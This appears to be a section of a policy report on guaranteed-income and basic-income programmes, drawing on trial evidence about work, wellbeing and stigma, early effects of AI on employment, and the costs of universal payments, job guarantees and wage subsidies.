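Most American guaranteed-income programmes were meant to be temporary. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 pilots in 40 states and the District of Columbia over the past decade, about twice as many as in Corinth and Mayhew's narrower count. Many cities paid for theirs with federal pandemic aid, which they had to commit by the end of 2024 and must spend by 31 December 2026. When that money or a charity's grant ran out, the payments usually stopped.

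Some governments have ended programmes early or banned them. Ontario began a three-year trial with about 4,000 participants in 2017, and a new Conservative government cancelled it the following year. Arkansas barred its cities and counties from running guaranteed-income programmes in 2023, and Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota followed in 2024. Harris County, Texas, planned to pay about 1,900 poor families $500 a month. The state's attorney general sued, arguing that the payments were an unconstitutional gift of public money, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked them in April 2024 before any were made. These programmes were small and mostly used federal money, so cost alone does not explain the opposition. Legislators who backed the bans mostly objected to paying people without requiring work.

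A few programmes have become permanent on a modest scale. Cook County, which includes Chicago, used pandemic aid to pay 3,250 households $500 a month for two years. In November 2025 its board put $7.5 million of county money into the 2026 budget for a permanent programme. The pilot had cost about $19.5 million a year. At $500 a month, the new budget would cover at most 1,250 households, and the board has to approve the money again every year.

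Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week from 2022, with no limit on what else they earned. Officials chose them by lottery from about 8,200 eligible applicants. The government announced in October 2025 that the scheme would become permanent, and in 2026 it set out a successor with 2,000 places, though each place lasts only three years. The scheme is easier to defend than a payment to anyone on a low income because it pays people for belonging to a profession that the public values.

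The Economic Security Project now recommends building support in the same way, one group at a time. It argues that voters already accept help at moments of disruption, such as a birth, a disaster or job loss, and that governments could pay for it from existing budgets. New Mexico's legislature has set up a pilot of this type that gives adults $1,000 a month, but the money is not fully unconditional because recipients must be in job training.

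The history of unemployment insurance is a reason to doubt part of this plan. States have cut it repeatedly, even though it already pays people at a moment of disruption and they have earned it by working. Payments around a birth may be more likely to last, because fewer voters expect a woman with a newborn to be looking for work.

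## Income support when there is much less paid work

Voters who object to unconditional payments mostly assume that the recipients could find a job. If there were much less paid work, many recipients could not, so the objection would be much weaker. But a government can replace the pay from a job more easily than the other things a job gives people.

### What a job gives besides pay

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town where the factory had closed. One woman who had lost her job told them that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive." Jahoda later described five benefits of a job besides pay. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others, gives them a shared purpose, gives them status and an identity, and keeps them active. She thought unemployment caused distress mainly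 by taking these away. Another psychologist, David Fryer, blamed the loss of income, which leaves people unable to plan ahead or control their lives.

If Fryer is right, a secure unconditional payment would prevent most of the harm of losing a job, but if Jahoda is right, most of it would remain. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a research review from the AI company Google DeepMind, concludes that both accounts are partly right. In an Australian study it describes, money worries predicted unemployed people's wellbeing best, and status, a structured day and a shared purpose also mattered, but social contact did not. Unemployed people in Europe see friends and family about as often as workers do, and those who drop out of clubs and outings seem to do so mostly because they can't afford them. Cash could therefore replace some of what Jahoda thought only a job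 could give.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment that separated work from pay among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. They offered a randomly chosen group eight weeks of part-time work, walking around their part of the camp and counting what their neighbours were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. The job paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the trial, also titled *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. Another group received the same amount just for answering a weekly survey, and a control group received 50 taka for the survey.

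Hsu, Hussam and others later ran a larger trial with 2,513 married couples, offering either the husband or the wife work or money for six weeks. *The Household at Work* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2024) also covers people who did the same job without pay. The table shows the effects, roughly in standard deviations, on an index that combines depression, stress, self-worth and similar measures.

| | Paid work | Equal cash | Unpaid work |
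|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +0.21 | +0.06* | – |
| Second trial, men | +0.11 | +0.02* | +0.02* |
| Second trial, women | +0.08 | +0.04* | +0.01* |

*Could easily be due to chance.

After eight weeks, 69% of the workers in the first trial were willing to work another week without pay. Of these, 77% still preferred to work when offered 200 taka for an easier activity instead. So about half of all the workers valued a week of the job, apart from its pay, at more than 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had saved before the trial.

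Joblessness was already normal in the camps. Only 11% of the people in the first trial had worked in the previous month, and everyone knew that the law restricted their work, so fear of looking lazy can explain little of the gain from working. The workers felt more valuable to their families, but Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the job's social side or its usefulness to the community mattered.

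These results may not carry over to richer places. The refugees typically spent about eight hours a day napping or sitting idle, and jobless people there have more to do. Jobs were also scarce in the camps, and the refugees who got one may have been proud to have work when their neighbours did not. If so, a programme that gave everyone a job would produce a smaller gain.

The near-zero effect of unpaid work casts doubt on the hope that volunteering will replace employment. Chan and colleagues report that older people who volunteer for as little as an hour or two a week have better health and a stronger sense of purpose, but healthier people may be more likely to volunteer. The researchers in the camps assigned unpaid work at random, which is a fairer test, but they tested only one dull task over six weeks. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people need to do something productive and be paid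 for it to get the full benefit. The data provide only weak support for this, because the sum of the effects of cash and unpaid work is not clearly smaller than the effect of paid work.

### Shame and the norm of working

Some of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking the social norm of working. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) followed Germans into retirement using a survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2009. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied with their lives as before. Long-term unemployed people became more satisfied when they retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) puts their gain at about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, twice the gain that newlyweds report. The researchers say at VoxEU that retirement restored their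 life satisfaction to its level before their last spell of unemployment.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) explain the gain as a change of identity, since a retired person is no longer failing to do what society expects of her. The effect was larger for men, who tend to face more pressure to earn, and for people whose retirement was outside their control. The larger effect in this second group makes it less likely that people retired when they were already starting to feel better.

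Retirement also brings a pension that lasts for life and doesn't require anyone to look for work, so some of the gain could come from the end of uncertainty and of dealings with the job centre. In that case the finding is encouraging for unconditional income, because a pension is the most common permanent payment without a work requirement. But people also regard a pension as earned, and they would not see a basic income for a healthy 30-year-old that way.

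Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, tested the norm differently, using seven years of a British household survey. Unemployed people felt better when unemployment in their region was higher, or when their partner or others in their household were also unemployed. The pattern was much stronger for men. It held when Clark compared the same people over time, so it does not just reflect who lives in high-unemployment areas. He also found that people whose wellbeing fell most when they lost a job were less likely to stay unemployed. If unemployment hurts less where it is common, people there may try less hard to find work, which would raise unemployment further.

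*Unemployment As A Social Norm* (Clark, 2001), an earlier version of the paper, reports that employed people often felt worse when those around them were out of work, perhaps because they feared for their own jobs. Widespread joblessness could therefore make unemployed people feel less ashamed while making those with jobs more anxious.

Less shame would not remove all the harm of losing a job. Chan and colleagues describe a Danish study of workers who lost their jobs when plants closed. Even with Denmark's generous benefits, their risk of dying was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later. Job loss has a larger effect on mortality where local unemployment is high, the opposite of Clark's pattern for wellbeing. When many others are out of work, people may feel less ashamed but still suffer more because they have less chance of finding another job.

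Retired people show that a large group can live well without jobs. In one study, about 70% had much the same wellbeing before and after they retired, about 25% dipped and recovered, and 5% improved. But early retirement seems to speed up the decline of memory and other mental abilities, and the 20–30% of people who feel they were forced to retire do noticeably worse than the rest. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that choice matters more than whether a person works. However, the illnesses and layoffs that force many people out of work also do harm themselves, and researchers can only partly adjust for this.

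Marienthal has since become the site of a job guarantee. From October 2020, the public employment service offered a voluntary, properly paid job to every long-term unemployed resident of the municipality that includes the old factory settlement. Maximilian Kasy, who also worked on the German cash trial, and Lukas Lehner evaluated the programme by randomly choosing who would start first and by comparing the town with similar ones. Participants had more money and security, and gained several of the benefits of work Jahoda described, including a more structured day and more recognition from others. Because participants received pay and work together, this trial, unlike the refugee trials, can't show how much each contributed.

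If joblessness became normal, people without work would probably lose less status, and a secure payment could deal with their money worries. They would still lack structure and purpose unless they found them elsewhere. But if machines replaced only a fifth of workers, the norm of working would survive and the displaced workers would still be breaking it.

### Which trial findings would carry over

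Most randomised trials of cash payments topped up a small number of people's wages for a few years, while employers were hiring. If there were much less paid work, payments might have to replace the entire wages of much of the population for life.

People would probably cut their work by more than the trials found. For *What is Work For?* (2026), Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from his employer, Google DeepMind. Most said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. A fifth said they would stay even if the guaranteed income were 120% of their salary, and this share was about the same for low and high earners.

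Lottery winners' behavior suggests that fewer people would leave work. In American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working, although the average prize in one of the American studies was $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners cut their hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave. This fits the earlier finding that American winners earn 52 cents less for each extra dollar, since people can earn much less without giving up work. But the winners' colleagues and friends were still working, and a universal payment would also affect how much they worked.

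A larger fall in work would matter less if machines had made labour less valuable. Suppose a woman's work is worth $25 an hour and, once she has enough to live on, she values an hour of free time at $15. If a grant leads her to work an hour less, the economy loses $25 of output and she gains free time worth $15, a net loss of $10. If machines can replace that hour of work for $8, her hour off produces a net gain of $7. A rule that required her to work in return for benefits would then waste $7 for each hour she worked.

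If she also enjoys the job so much that an hour of it is worth $10 to her on top of the $8 she produces, the total is $18, which is more than her free time is worth, so she should stay. Economists who have modelled falling wages therefore conclude that a society should phase out work gradually, beginning with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Present welfare systems do the reverse, because their work requirements fall mainly on people with low earning power. An unconditional payment leaves the choice to the worker, who knows how much she likes the job.

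This argument depends on labour losing value, which may not happen. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cites a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In the model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can rise indefinitely. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. During the transition, some work could become more valuable while other work lost value. A payment large enough to live on could then draw nurses and electricians out of jobs that machines cannot yet do, and society would lose valuable work.

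The wellbeing results are harder to apply to a world with much less paid work, because the trials mostly measured the effect of extra money on people with jobs. Nearly all the German participants were working at the start, and the payments did not noticeably reduce employment. Bohmann and colleagues think this probably contributed to the gains in mental health, because recipients kept the benefits of work that Jahoda described. Someone whose payment replaces her wage would lose her job and have no more money than before, so the German result is a poor guide to how she would feel.

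She would be much worse off without the payment, though, and the trials do not measure the value of preventing a loss, while evidence on job loss does. In one study that Chan and colleagues cite, plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Wealth protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe. Attitudes to work also differ between the two, but comparisons between American states also suggest that safety nets matter, since more generous unemployment benefits weaken the link between unemployment and suicide. A payment that did little for the mood of low-paid workers in Texas might still prevent a great deal of distress among people who had just lost their only income.

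The gains might also last longer if payments were permanent and universal. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Google-funded pilots recently paid people about $1,300 a month for a year. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes a recipient whose mother and sister moved in with her within three months, so she was supporting them and her toddler. A universal payment would have given her mother and sister their own money. Sharing within families may partly explain why the American gains faded, and it would dilute a payment much less if everyone received one.

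Findings on take-up should transfer better than the others, because forms and missing records are obstacles however many people have jobs. Missing records could become a bigger problem, since governments learn where many people live and what they earn from employers and tax returns. If millions of people stopped earning, many would disappear from the records used to pay people automatically. A universal payment would need a register that does not depend on having a job.

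The stigma of claiming should also fall. In Besley and Coate's model, claiming is shameful because others take it as a sign that the claimant dislikes work, and they would have no reason to think so if there were no jobs. During a long transition, however, neighbours could not easily tell whether someone had lost her job to a machine or had stopped looking, so the shame could last for years after jobs in her line of work became scarce.

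### What AI has done to employment so far

Total employment has not yet changed much. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AI at Google DeepMind, wrote in October 2026 that the capabilities of AI agents had grown exponentially while the wider economy seemed almost unchanged. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that large changes will come only when agents become good at working together, which most tests of AI do not measure. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment.

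The clearest early signs of AI reducing employment are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) used payroll records to show that employment had fallen among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this decline. A 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but some sign that employers were hiring fewer young ones.

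Forecasts for the next decade or so differ widely. Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs there over 15 years and create a similar number, according to *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), a report for a network that promotes basic income. If she is right, Germany mainly needs to help people change jobs rather than permanently replace their wages.

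### Comparing the proposals

Governments and companies have nevertheless begun to discuss basic income. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said the idea deserves serious consideration, and his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants people to own a share of the productivity AI creates, and that Elon Musk has called for a government-funded "Universal High Income". Anthropic says it is trying to prevent or minimise job losses and that the main challenge will be to share the gains widely. In a separate list of ideas, Anthropic suggests more support for displaced workers and perhaps taxes on automation if AI causes moderate job losses and falling wages, and it keeps its most ambitious ideas for a faster change.

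The designs differ most in whom they leave out. The table shows three people's yearly pre-tax income under invented versions of each policy. The displaced-worker payment replaces 60% of a lost wage, the wage subsidy makes up half of any fall in pay, and the guaranteed job pays $25,000.

| | Pay falls from $40,000 to $20,000 | Loses a $40,000 job and finds no other | Graduate who cannot find a first job |
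|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Universal payment of $12,000 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Payment to displaced workers | $20,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| Wage subsidy | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Job guarantee | $25,000, if she switches | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Paying only displaced workers gives the most to people with the most to lose, and it costs a fraction of what paying everyone would. But it misses workers whose pay falls and young people whom nobody hires, the two groups that AI seems likely to affect first. Officials would also have to decide whether someone lost her job because of AI, a recession or a bad manager, when often all three contributed. Workers would have to apply, prove their case and risk refusal, the same obstacles that keep people from getting existing benefits.

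Wage subsidies suit conditions where pay falls before jobs disappear, and they preserve whatever people get from work besides money. Their cost grows as labour loses value. If the value of a worker's hour falls from $20 to $15, a subsidy of $5 restores her pay. If it falls to $5, the government has to provide $15 of every $20, and the employer pays so little that the job resembles one under a job guarantee.

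**Job guarantees** have the best evidence on wellbeing, from Marienthal and the refugee camps, and American voters prefer them to a basic income. Chan and colleagues add two larger examples. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on conservation work during the Depression, lengthened participants' lives by about a year. In the Gulf states, where governments have employed most working citizens, public employees report being happier than private ones. Gulf public jobs also pay more and demand less, so their popularity doesn't show that people enjoy guaranteed work itself. Many young people there stay unemployed while they wait for a government job.

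Nobody knows how people would feel about a guaranteed job that a machine could clearly do better. The refugees did work a charity wanted done, and people who did the same task unpaid gained almost nothing, so the wage may have mattered as a sign that the work was worth something. A wage for pointless work might not have the same effect. Researchers could test this by offering two groups the same paid task and truthfully telling one group that software could do it at no cost.

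A voluntary job guarantee and a modest universal payment could run together. In the survey by Jacobs, 26% of workers valued their job mainly for the money, a third mainly for its purpose or interest, 23% for the company and 17% for the status. The proportions were similar across income levels and occupations. People who work mainly for the money might be content with a payment, but many of the others would look for something like a job, so either policy alone would fail one of these groups.

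### What a universal payment would cost

*The Cost of Basic Income* put the gross cost of an American scheme at about $3.4 trillion a year and the net cost at about $540 billion, because most people would pay much of their grant back in tax. The difference depends on people having wages to tax. If 25 million adults who would otherwise repay their whole $12,000 grant lost all their other income, the net cost would rise by $300 billion, or more than half, while the gross cost would stay the same.

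In the four-person country from the start of the report, residents earned a total of $96,000, and a 50% tax on those earnings paid for a $12,000 grant to each of them. Now suppose machines produce the same $96,000 and one person owns all the machines.

| | Everyone's income comes from wages | One person owns the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Budget for the universal grant | $48,000 | $48,000 |
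| Budget for the equivalent negative income tax | $19,000 | $36,000 |
| Residents with more than $12,000 after tax | 3 | 1 |

The country can still afford the grant with the same 50% tax if the tax applies to profits as fully as it did to wages. Taxing profits that fully is the hard part, because companies can move profits abroad far more easily than workers can move. The table also shows that a negative income tax loses much of its budget advantage when most people have no earnings, because nearly everyone then qualifies for the full amount.

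Even so, Google DeepMind researchers favour a negative income tax as the anchor of a "least regret" strategy, one that should work tolerably well however fast AI advances. Their paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies with an automated system of several AI agents. A negative income tax suits a government facing this uncertainty, since the payments rise automatically when wages fall and cost little if they don't. But the agents' scores are not evidence about how people respond, and the income test would still leave some eligible people unpaid. An essay with the same title by Jacobs and Imas (2026) compares eleven policies on how well they would protect people's welfare, whether they would leave people with power over their own lives, how feasible they are and whether they would hold up in different scenarios.

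A public fund could pay a dividend without an annual tax, but if it paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need about $75 trillion to give every American adult $12,000 a year, or about $6 trillion to give each of them $1,000. A universal high income of $60,000 a year for every adult would cost about $15 trillion annually, roughly half of current US GDP, so the proposal makes sense only if AI first makes the economy much larger.

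People who live on such payments would depend on whoever controls the payments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that rich countries already make large transfers to old and disabled people whose labour has little market value, and that nothing rules out continuing these transfers indefinitely. However, those recipients have working relatives, and most of the old ones once paid taxes. The Gulf states are a less reassuring precedent. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, some governments there cut subsidies on necessities, and the authorities often responded to protests with repression, according to Chan and colleagues.

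Altman's idea of ownership partly addresses this. Alaska's legislature could cut the dividend because it controls the oil fund's earnings, but it would have found it harder to take away shares that residents held in their own names. However, owners can sell their shares, and anyone who sold in a bad year would get no income from them afterwards. A rule against selling would prevent that, but it would also remove some of the control that ownership is supposed to give.
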